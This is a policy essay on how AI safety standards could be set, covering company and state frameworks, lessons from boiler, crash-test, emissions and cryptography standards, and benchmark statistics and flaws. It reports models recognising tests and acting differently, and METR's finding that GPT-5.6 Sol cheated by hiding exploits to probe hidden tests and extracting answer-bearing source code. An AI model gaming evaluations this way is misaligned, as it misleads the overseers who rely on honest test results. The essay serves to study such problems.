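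OpenAI has proposed safety principles for training frontier AI, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Under these principles, several senior managers would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

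The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. It is narrower than most proposed standards but applies earlier, which matters if a model can do damage before its developer decides whether to release it. Its main weakness is that the reviewers all work for the company. Giving the chief scientist a veto helps, but the chief scientist still has the same employer as the people who want the training run to continue.

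The guidelines also bring back pass criteria on a smaller scale. OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set specific thresholds that block a run. Developers would still have to justify those thresholds in their safety cases.

### Published plans and outside verifiers

No American law yet requires a company to convince an official that its safety case is sound before releasing a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this approach "trust but verify" in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies get powers to check their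 claims.

SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy, so it partly addresses the concern of those who want to settle the science first. Singer and colleagues think the law's effect depends on choices California is still making, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also say the state needs a stronger supply of evaluators and assessors. California is therefore further along in trusting what developers say than in verifying it.

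OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example of what companies publish under this system. It serves both California's law and the EU's AI Act. It covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around human oversight. OpenAI says it drew on standards including ISO 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, which gives the framework an outside, though dated, reference point.

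Other American measures put more weight on the people who do the checking:

- Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which gives auditors time to develop methods but leaves them well behind the current models until then.
- The draft Great American AI Act, a federal proposal, relies on licensed verification organisations.
- California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over harm.
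- California's AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that people be able to report auditors for misconduct.

Private verifiers can hire specialists faster than a government department, and may update their methods more often. But if developers choose and pay their own verifier, the least demanding one may attract the most business. SB 813's original design made this worse, because a careless certificate would have protected the developer in court and misled the public. A licensing body could withdraw a bad verifier's licence, but only if it could recognise bad verification. AB 1405's register would help people find out who did an audit, which is useful after a failure, but not whether the audit was any good.

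### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which applies the same approach without a law. Duball took the accord as a sign that the United States would stay with self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Three weeks earlier, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs had asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

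The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

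The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the companies and agreed on dates (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). By the end of December, each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By the end of January 2027, each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and would aim to have held the first meeting of the board committee.

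On that timetable, a company could hire its auditor a month before it had any minimum standards to audit against. Under the accord, the auditor also assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Two companies could therefore both get clean audits for very different levels of protection.

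### Whether an auditor needs a pass criterion too

The accord illustrates the main objection to judging arguments and conduct. An auditor needs criteria to decide whether what a company did is good enough. If researchers can't agree on which test score is acceptable, they may not agree on which safety argument is either.

How serious this is depends on what the auditor has to decide. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own plan by comparing the plan with the records. If the company promised to review every high-priority alert within an hour, the auditor can check the logs. This requires no theory of AI safety, but a company with a vague plan will pass easily, and Stelling and colleagues found plenty of vagueness in companies' safety policies. SB 53 and the accord mostly concern whether a company followed its plan, but a safety case requires the auditor to decide whether the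 plan is adequate, which is much harder.

Supporters can reply that people often judge reasoned arguments without setting a numerical criterion in advance. A reviewer could reject the invented safety case above because the company never tested whether its filter and its monitoring fail together. The reviewer wouldn't need to know how many successful attacks society should tolerate. Other cases would fail because the evidence came from an earlier version of the model, or because the company ignored an obvious route to theft. A regulator could also publish a list of objections that every case must answer, and add to it after each incident, without deciding beforehand which answers would be sufficient.

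This reply is convincing when the safety argument is bad, but less so when it is good. A reviewer who finds no flaw may have missed one that a better reviewer would find, and still has to decide whether ten undetected harmful requests are acceptable. Like testing, though to a lesser degree, reviewing arguments is better at exposing danger than at establishing safety. It is still an improvement on testing if it covers theft, monitoring and the conditions of use, which a test score leaves out.

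### What case-by-case judgement costs

The first problem with judging safety arguments is that decisions would be less consistent. Suppose that review panels reach the right decision on borderline cases 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Two panels reading the same case would disagree 32% of the time. A company whose case was rejected would have good reason to ask why a rival's was approved, and a developer planning a model could not be sure what would satisfy the reviewers. De Mooy made much the same complaint about the secret reviews of summer 2026. Publishing decisions would set precedents and make later decisions easier to predict, but a safety case for a dangerous model describes the model's weak points, so reviewers would have to withhold some of the most useful reasoning.

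Judging safety arguments also takes a lot of expert labour. Running GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy again takes little work, but reviewing the safety case for such a model might require specialists in network security, machine learning, statistics and the company's own infrastructure. They would have to repeat the review after any important change to the model or its safeguards. OpenAI's proposal would add a review for each frontier run of reinforcement learning. Barnett and Thiergart want outside auditors to have the same access as the developer's own staff. They suggest that outsiders test the model before the developer does, and again after reviewing the developer's results.

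Few people can do this work, and the companies under review want to hire them. For example, according to the notes to *Trust but Verify*, one of the report's writers has since joined the California agency that receives incident reports under SB 53, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they make it harder to find reviewers who have never worked for the companies and are unlikely to do so later.

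Regulators could save some of this labour by demanding a full safety case only for models above a capability threshold. Barnett and Thiergart recommend something similar, with conservative red lines that halt development until the developer can make a principled case for safety. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide thresholds in November 2026. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they can reliably monitor the model's behaviour.

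The thresholds would rest on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

where *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower values are better. The measure is cheap and doesn't require anyone to build a dangerous task. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the values that OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The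 proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.

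## What other fields show about standards written before the theory was settled

Like some earlier safety rules, one based on perplexity would rely on a poorly understood measure. Engineers and officials in older fields often wrote standards before they could explain the failures they wanted to prevent. Their experience suggests that a useful standard needs an agreed way to tell when something has failed, but not a settled theory of why things fail. A settled theory also isn't enough to make a standard work. Volkswagen cheated on vehicle-emissions tests for years, even though the tests rested on well-understood chemistry.

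*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) draws lessons for AI from banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. It concludes that the first version of a standard for a new technology is likely to be imperfect, so people should monitor whether it works and adjust it. The histories of boilers, crash tests, emissions tests and cryptography mostly support this conclusion, although different things went wrong in each.

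### Steam boilers

In the 1820s, nobody could properly explain why boilers on American steamboats exploded. One popular theory was that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen blew up. After an explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia, to investigate. The Institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the hydrogen theory. Few people on the rivers learned of this because the Institute printed only 500 copies of the report. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) tells this history and estimates what the laws that followed achieved.

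Congress passed the first steamboat safety law in 1838. It required two inspections a year but set no test protocol or pass criterion. The inspectors' only income from the work was the $5 that boat owners paid them per visit, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law carried penalties, including manslaughter charges for negligent crews, but Langlois and colleagues found that it had no measurable effect on explosions.

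A second law, passed in 1852, supplied what the first had lacked. Once a year, an inspector had to test each boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. The government now paid the inspectors, who could order changes. The law also required safety valves and licensed engineers.

From 1853 to 1860, the rate of explosions per mile travelled averaged about 63% below what Langlois and colleagues projected from the earlier trend. Their paper is a first draft, and the cause of the drop is hard to isolate, because the rate had already fallen by about 90% since 1825 and owners were adopting better pumps and gauges at around the same time. Langlois and colleagues suspect that federally funded research improved safety more than either law did. Still, only the law with a defined test and a pass criterion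 had a visible effect, and the new way of paying inspectors may explain part of it.

Neither law covered factories. More than 2,000 American boilers exploded during the 1880s, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In March 1905, a boiler explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people. The state adopted a short set of rules, and ASME followed with a national code in 1914, over the objections of some manufacturers and railway managers.

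For a cylindrical boiler, the 1914 code set the highest allowed pressure with a simple formula:

P = *TtE* / (*RF*)

*T* is the tensile strength of the metal plate, *t* its thickness, *E* the strength of the joints as a fraction of the plate's, *R* the boiler's inside radius, and *F* a safety factor, normally 5. For a boiler with a radius of 30 inches, made of half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 psi and joints 80% as strong, the formula gives a maximum pressure of about 147 psi, compared with 733 psi without the safety factor.

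ASME's committee could calculate the average stress in a plate but not how a crack would grow through it. Alan Griffith, a British engineer, published the founding paper on fracture in 1921, but engineers had no workable theory for metals until the 1950s. Before that, the safety factor had to cover cracks, corrosion, bad riveting and anything else the committee couldn't calculate. Later committees lowered it to 4 and then 3.5 as materials and methods improved.

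The approach had limits. *Finite Element Analysis of Pressure Vessels* (Jones, 1989) describes an autoclave (a pressurised oven) in California that exploded in 1988 during its first operating cycle, even though it had undergone a water-pressure test. Autoclaves with quick-opening doors go through repeated changes of pressure and temperature, which a single pressure test doesn't reproduce. However, engineers had used one method of designing vessel supports for about 40 years before computer analysis showed it was inexact, and Jones noted that vast numbers of those vessels had operated safely.

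Rules seem to have encouraged invention when they left the design open. The 1852 law required steam gauges, and Americans patented about 30 in the following years, up from almost none before. The Treasury had less success with a particular device, the Evans Patent Safety Guard. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats the device's history as a failure of scientific technology.

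ASME's code also took in better theory later. Until about 1964 it relied on formulas for each part of a vessel. A new code for nuclear plants then let designers calculate stresses throughout the vessel, and it set different limits for different ways the vessel could fail. *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Evaluation and Equivalence Study* (Oland, Lower and Rose, 2017) covers seven groups of failure modes, including brittle fracture and fatigue. Absorbing all this made the code much longer. By ASME's own count, the first edition had 114 small pages and the 2001 edition had more than 16,000.

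### Crash tests

The US government began issuing safety standards for cars in 1967, when researchers knew roughly how much force a body could take but had no good theory of brain injury. The law required the standards to be objective, and carmakers soon used that requirement to challenge them in court. In 1972, in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, a federal appeals court sent back a rule on airbags and similar devices because the government hadn't specified the test dummy precisely enough for repeatable results. The court wanted two laboratories to be able to use equivalent dummies, but it didn't ask for a theory of injury. The government responded by writing a detailed specification for a dummy.

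The pass criterion for head injuries was cruder than the dummy. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted the Head Injury Criterion:

HIC = *T* × *A*^2.5

where *A* is the average acceleration of the dummy's head, in multiples of gravity, over an interval of *T* seconds. The tester uses whichever interval gives the highest value. An average of 60 g over 15 milliseconds scores about 420, and 80 g over the same time scores about 860. The curve behind the formula came from a small number of experiments on cadavers and animals. It ignores rotation of the head, which many researchers think is an important cause of brain injury. NHTSA first set the limit at 1,000 and in 2000 changed it to 700 over a shorter interval.

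The legal standards fixed all four parts, since a carmaker can't sell a car that fails. At the end of the 1970s, NHTSA added a consumer programme that crashed cars at 35 miles per hour, 5 miles per hour faster than the legal test, and published the results. The programme introduced star ratings in 1993 and later covered side crashes and rollover. It had a protocol and a scale, and carmakers competed for stars even though the only consequence was publicity.

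Some carmakers have designed cars for the exact crash test they would face. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a test in which only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury cars tested did well, although the 11 had generally done well in older tests. Manufacturers then strengthened their cars, but some strengthened only the driver's side. When the Institute repeated the crash on the passenger's side with seven small SUVs that had top ratings on the driver's side, only one would have earned a top rating there too. A good score on the original test had come to show less about the safety of the whole car, although nobody had cheated. The Institute began rating the passenger's side as well.

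The crash tests also created steady demand for research on dummies and injuries. But frontal tests relied for decades on a dummy the size of an average man, which probably drew attention away from injuries to women and smaller people.

### Vehicle emissions

By the time American regulators wrote emissions limits, scientists had shown that exhaust gases form smog in sunlight, and laboratories could measure those gases accurately. In 1970 Congress demanded cuts of about 90%, which carmakers did not yet have the technology to achieve. The deadlines slipped, but carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most new American cars from 1975. The standard therefore encouraged research into cleaner cars, but much less research into better tests.

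The emissions standard fixed all four parts. The construct was the mass of each pollutant emitted per mile. For the protocol, testers ran the car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds based on a drive through Los Angeles. The pass criterion was a legal limit, and a car that exceeded it couldn't go on sale.

Standardizing the emissions test made results comparable, but it also made the test easy to detect. Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect when a car was being tested. It turned the emissions controls fully on during tests and turned them down during ordinary driving.

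In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from diesel cars on real roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW was mostly near or below the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults. In September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval of its next diesel models, it admitted to using software that reduced emissions only during official tests. It later acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

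Regulators had reason to expect something like this. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines settled American charges that their software reduced emissions controls on the highway. European officials were already working on a road test before the scandal, and the European Union has required one for new models since September 2017. It initially let diesel cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80. Officials accepted the looser limit because the road test, though harder for software to recognise, was less precise.

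### Post-quantum cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open connection. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind most of today's systems, so in December 2016 NIST invited researchers to submit replacements. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization Process* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST chose among the submissions.

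NIST defined success much more precisely than anyone has for AI safety. Suppose that an attacker sees either the real secret key or a random one and has to guess which. The attacker may ask for the decryption of any other message. For a general-purpose system, the attacker's advantage,

|Pr(correct guess) − ½|,

has to be negligibly small for any attack that is feasible to run. NIST also defined five categories of strength so that people could compare submissions. But no test could show that nobody would ever find an attack, so the protocol was to publish the algorithms, invite everyone to break them, and wait. An algorithm that survived might become a standard, and one that didn't would drop out.

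In July 2022, NIST's *Third Round Status Report* advanced four candidates for further study. One was SIKE, which relied on the difficulty of finding a certain kind of map between two elliptic curves. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had broken it. *SIKE Broken* (Schneier, 2022) quotes their summary, which says an attack on the smallest version took about an hour on one processor core. The processor was old, according to Communications of the ACM, and no quantum computer was involved. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from the 1990s to recover the secret from extra points on the curve that SIKE included in its public keys. SIKE's designers accepted the result and recommended against using SIKE.

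The process worked in that SIKE was still a candidate when it was broken. NIST had held it for another round instead of selecting it with the first winners, so the only damage was some wasted effort. But SIKE had survived more than four years of public review by experts before an attack broke it within an hour. A long record of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security than it looks, even in a field with exact definitions.

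NIST also rejected BIKE, a candidate algorithm that nobody had fully broken. BIKE sometimes fails to decrypt a message, and an attacker can learn from the failures. For its smallest version, the failure rate had to be no more than about 2^−128. Researchers found weak keys that raised the average to at least 2^−117, roughly 2,000 times too high. A laboratory could not have discovered this by counting failures, because it would have needed about 10^35 attempts to expect one. BIKE's designers changed the decoder, and later analysis suggested that another small change would meet the target. In March 2025 NIST nonetheless chose a rival, HQC, because researchers' estimates of HQC's failure rate had stayed stable. Alagic and colleagues call the analysis of HQC more mature. NIST could therefore require mature analysis of each algorithm without waiting for the whole field to mature.

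NIST also didn't wait for proof that the underlying problems are hard, which nobody has for any of the algorithms it selected. It chose HQC partly because HQC rests on different mathematics from the main standard, published in August 2024, so one discovery would be less likely to defeat both. The competition probably encouraged research by giving cryptographers specific algorithms to attack and a prominent place to report a successful attack. During the fourth round, cryptographers also made progress against Classic McEliece, a candidate based on a 1978 design that many people had considered especially safe. This didn't threaten the submitted version, but it weakened the argument that the design was safe because it had survived so long.

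### Which comparisons hold for AI

| | Boilers | Crash tests | Emissions tests | Cryptography | AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts agree on what failure is? | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly for taking over a network, not for deception |
| Does ordinary use supply frequent data on failures? | Yes | Yes | Only if someone measures on the road | Rarely | Rarely for severe harm |
| Can the product behave differently when tested? | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
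| Does someone try to defeat the protection? | Sometimes, by tampering with safety valves | Rarely | Yes, the manufacturer did | Yes | Yes, in cases of misuse |

Boilers are the best evidence that a standard can work before the theory is settled. AI testing also lacks a settled theory, but boiler engineers had frequent accidents to learn from. With about 100,000 boilers in service in 1890, more than 2,000 explosions in a decade works out to at least one per 500 boilers each year. Explosions were common enough that a badly wrong code would soon have been noticed. Road deaths give car regulators similar feedback. Severe AI incidents are still rare, so a bad threshold could stay in place unnoticed for years, and the first clear evidence against it might be a catastrophe.

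Boilers also operate under conditions that engineers can list, such as pressure, temperature, water level and corrosion. More pressure is always more dangerous, so a test at one and a half times the working pressure also covers every lower pressure. A tester could do something similar for dangerous capabilities by giving a model several times the computing budget of a likely attacker. That would provide a useful margin, but only for computing. A different prompt or tool might reveal an ability that no amount of extra computing would, and nobody knows what multiple of the attacker's budget would correspond to the boiler code's factor of five.

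Some manufacturers improve their scores more than their products, which is a problem for both crash tests and AI benchmarks. The Institute could address this by crashing the other side of the car, because a car has only a few sides and physics limits how it can hit something. An AI evaluator who finds that a developer has trained for one set of tasks can write another, but there are far more possible tasks than ways to crash a car. The 1972 court ruling is more directly relevant to AI testing. A regulator may be able to defend a test with an incomplete scientific basis if the regulator specifies the instrument well enough for others to repeat the result.

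Emissions tests are the closest match for alignment evaluations, since a model, like Volkswagen's cars, may behave differently when it recognises a test. The remedy for cars was to measure the same gas outside the test with portable instruments. This worked because everyone agreed on what nitrogen oxides were, and neither the car nor its maker could change what came out of the exhaust once the instrument was attached. But an evaluator who monitors a model in ordinary use still has to decide whether a particular answer was deceptive. Another difference is that Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to defeat the test, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors for the people responsible, but a model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

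Cryptography and dangerous-capability testing both involve intelligent adversaries. In both, many failed attempts leave open whether something can be done, and one success settles it. Public competition might therefore suit tests of safeguards, where outsiders could try to get past a developer's filters and publish the result once that was safe. But in cryptography, everyone agrees that recovering a key proves a break, so the designers of SIKE could not argue that the attack was unrealistic. AISI's network ranges come fairly close to that clarity, since a model either takes over the network or doesn't, though a company can still argue that the simulated network was easier than a real one.

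Medical devices offer a precedent for deciding when a changed product needs another test. In the United States, a device that is "substantially equivalent" to an approved one can reach the market faster. Small changes can accumulate until a device differs greatly from the one regulators examined, a problem called predicate creep. Narayanan and colleagues think equivalence would be even harder to judge for AI. Developers keep adjusting their models, nobody can reliably predict how a change in training data will affect risk, and two systems that looked equivalent before release may behave differently in different settings. Approval based on equivalence requires some understanding of which changes matter, so it depends more on theory than a rule requiring a new test after every significant change does.

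## Whether capability scores measure the risk

Retesting a model after every significant change gives a regulator an up-to-date score, but a score isn't yet a reason to restrict anything. To get from the number to a restriction, the regulator has to argue something like this:

1. The model completes a certain share of the tasks in a test.
2. It does so because it has a broader capability, such as finding flaws in software.
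3. A real attacker could get the model to use that capability.
4. The attacker would then do more harm than they could have done without the model.

Any of these claims can be false even when the ones before it are true. A model may pass a test because it saw the answers in training, or fail because the answer key is wrong. Both are problems of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. A capable model may also be of little use to someone who can't tell its good advice from its bad advice. And an attacker who uses the model well may achieve no more than they could have with a search engine.

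### Luck near the threshold

Even the model's success rate on the test is only an estimate. On AISI's network range, 3 successes in 10 attempts could plausibly have come from a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The range ends there because a model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten less than 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would succeed three times or fewer about as rarely.

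A longer test measures a model's success rate more precisely, but it can still misclassify models close to the threshold. Suppose a law treats a model as dangerous once it answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly. A model with a true rate of 75% has about a 15% chance of reaching that threshold by luck, and one with a true rate of 85% has about a 7% chance of missing it. If the second model's developer can run the test three times and submit the lowest score, the chance of missing the threshold rises to about 19%. With 1,000 questions these errors would almost disappear, but few governments could commission 1,000 sound expert questions on virology.

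A regulator can decide who bears the risk of a wrong result. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 80%, its model must score 72 or lower. Few dangerous models would pass, but the model with a true rate of 75% would fail about 72% of the time. A standard would have to decide whether that failure rate is acceptable, because statistics alone can't determine it.

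Testers who can run only a few attempts per task can also use information from other tasks. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats the success rates on a benchmark's tasks as draws from a mixture of beta distributions, flexible curves between 0 and 1. With five attempts per task, its estimates stayed close to a reference that used 80. This could save a lot of money on a benchmark with many tasks, but it can't narrow the interval for a single network range.

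### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions of a similar kind.

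A model that always solves the same 50 tasks out of 100 has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 50%, with no error. The standard error of 5 points applies only to its generalised accuracy, meaning its accuracy across all the tasks the 100 were drawn from, because a different 100 might have included more that it can solve. A regulator needs the generalised figure, since attackers won't limit themselves to the questions on the test.

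To estimate it, Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models, which other fields have used for a long time. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *a* is the AI model's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the question. The evaluator treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the results. An AI model with an ability of 1 would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 73% of the time, and one of difficulty 2 only 27% of the time. Averaging over the whole distribution of difficulties gives the generalised accuracy. This is close to the cognitive school's idea of ability as a hidden trait.

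Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*. A regulator could therefore correctly report that one model scored higher than another on the test, yet have no good evidence that it is better at science questions in general.

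The usual shortcut for the margin of error is to divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy, but it is valid for generalised accuracy. Running each question several times made those intervals narrower, and the mixed models made them narrower still but required more assumptions about the data.

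The method also estimates how hard each question is for AI models. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. This complicates setting a threshold at "expert-level" questions, because the label describes what people find hard, or what the question writers thought they would.

Benchmark writers rarely draw questions at random from a defined set. The population of "similar questions" that a benchmark is supposed to represent is therefore only loosely defined, and no statistical model can supply the missing definition.

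### Faulty questions and remembered answers

All of these calculations assume that the test marks correct answers as correct. Audits of three well-known software and mathematics benchmarks found that this assumption failed far more often than most users had expected.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the change. The benchmark is a cleaned-up version of an older one, and three experts had reviewed every problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a hidden test that rejected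 working solutions. One test, for example, required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, about three points above the best reported score of 80.9%. Much of the apparent slowdown in progress may have come from these faulty problems.

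OpenAI also found an error in the opposite direction. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible to solve from the description, and in one case the model's reasoning drew on the release notes for the finished software. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, so they had seen at least some of the material in training. Correcting a score for both errors would require knowing how large each error is for each model.

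OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later had to withdraw the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Automated reviewers counted 200 broken tasks and human engineers counted 249. As before, some tests were too strict, while others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The top model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, but only about 70% were sound. It must therefore have passed at least about a third of the broken ones, either because the tests were lax or because it guessed or remembered what they required.

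*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reports that the center's staff reproduced OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 on this benchmark. Two organisations could get the same score from a test in which nearly a third of the tasks were broken, because both would be using the same faulty tasks.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, the *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure had risen to 42% by June, when Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4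 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which would be hard for a regulator to accept in an official test.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts, reports that correcting the benchmark raised scores but left the ranking of the models much the same. The errors therefore mattered little to researchers who mainly compare models, but such errors matter much more when a rule uses a fixed threshold. If a fifth of an answer key is wrong, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly may score only 48%, and a rule that applies to scores of 50% or more would miss it.

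None of these benchmarks tests dangerous capabilities, and a hacking challenge that is solved by finding a hidden string is harder to mark wrongly than a proof or a piece of software. But question sets in biology and chemistry have the same weakness as FrontierMath, because they depend on answer keys that experts wrote. OpenAI and Epoch both used AI models to find the faults, so such audits will probably get cheaper. A standard could reasonably require one before a score has legal consequences.

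### What counts as success

A test with sound tasks can also give several scores for one model. The clearest case involves the 50% time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it isn't how long the model can keep running.

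METR fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. One way to write it is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of completing it, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is 11.3 hours, the model completes one-hour tasks about 92% of the time and 40-hour tasks about 22% of the time. The horizon is therefore a point on a slope. An attacker who can try repeatedly may care about much longer tasks, and a company that needs dependable work may care only about much shorter ones.

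In June 2026, METR (2026) reported its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with that setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

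| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work. METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The two larger estimates therefore describe tasks far longer than any the model attempted. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

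A law might require stronger safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week. The same behaviour would put the model below that threshold under METR's usual scoring rule and above it under either alternative. A standard could fix the scoring rule in advance, but the right rule depends on the danger. If the concern is that AI will automate research, a cheating attempt should count as a failure, because a model that steals the answer has done no research. In a test for cyberattack risk, though, extracting hidden source code looks a lot like the ability the tester wanted to find. METR also thinks prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the standard would have to fix those too.

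METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. In an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and could treat even the top of that range as consistent with low risk. An imprecise measurement is good enough when the whole range falls on one side of the risk threshold, but by the summer of 2026 that was no longer true of the best models on this test.

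### Whether another laboratory would get the same score

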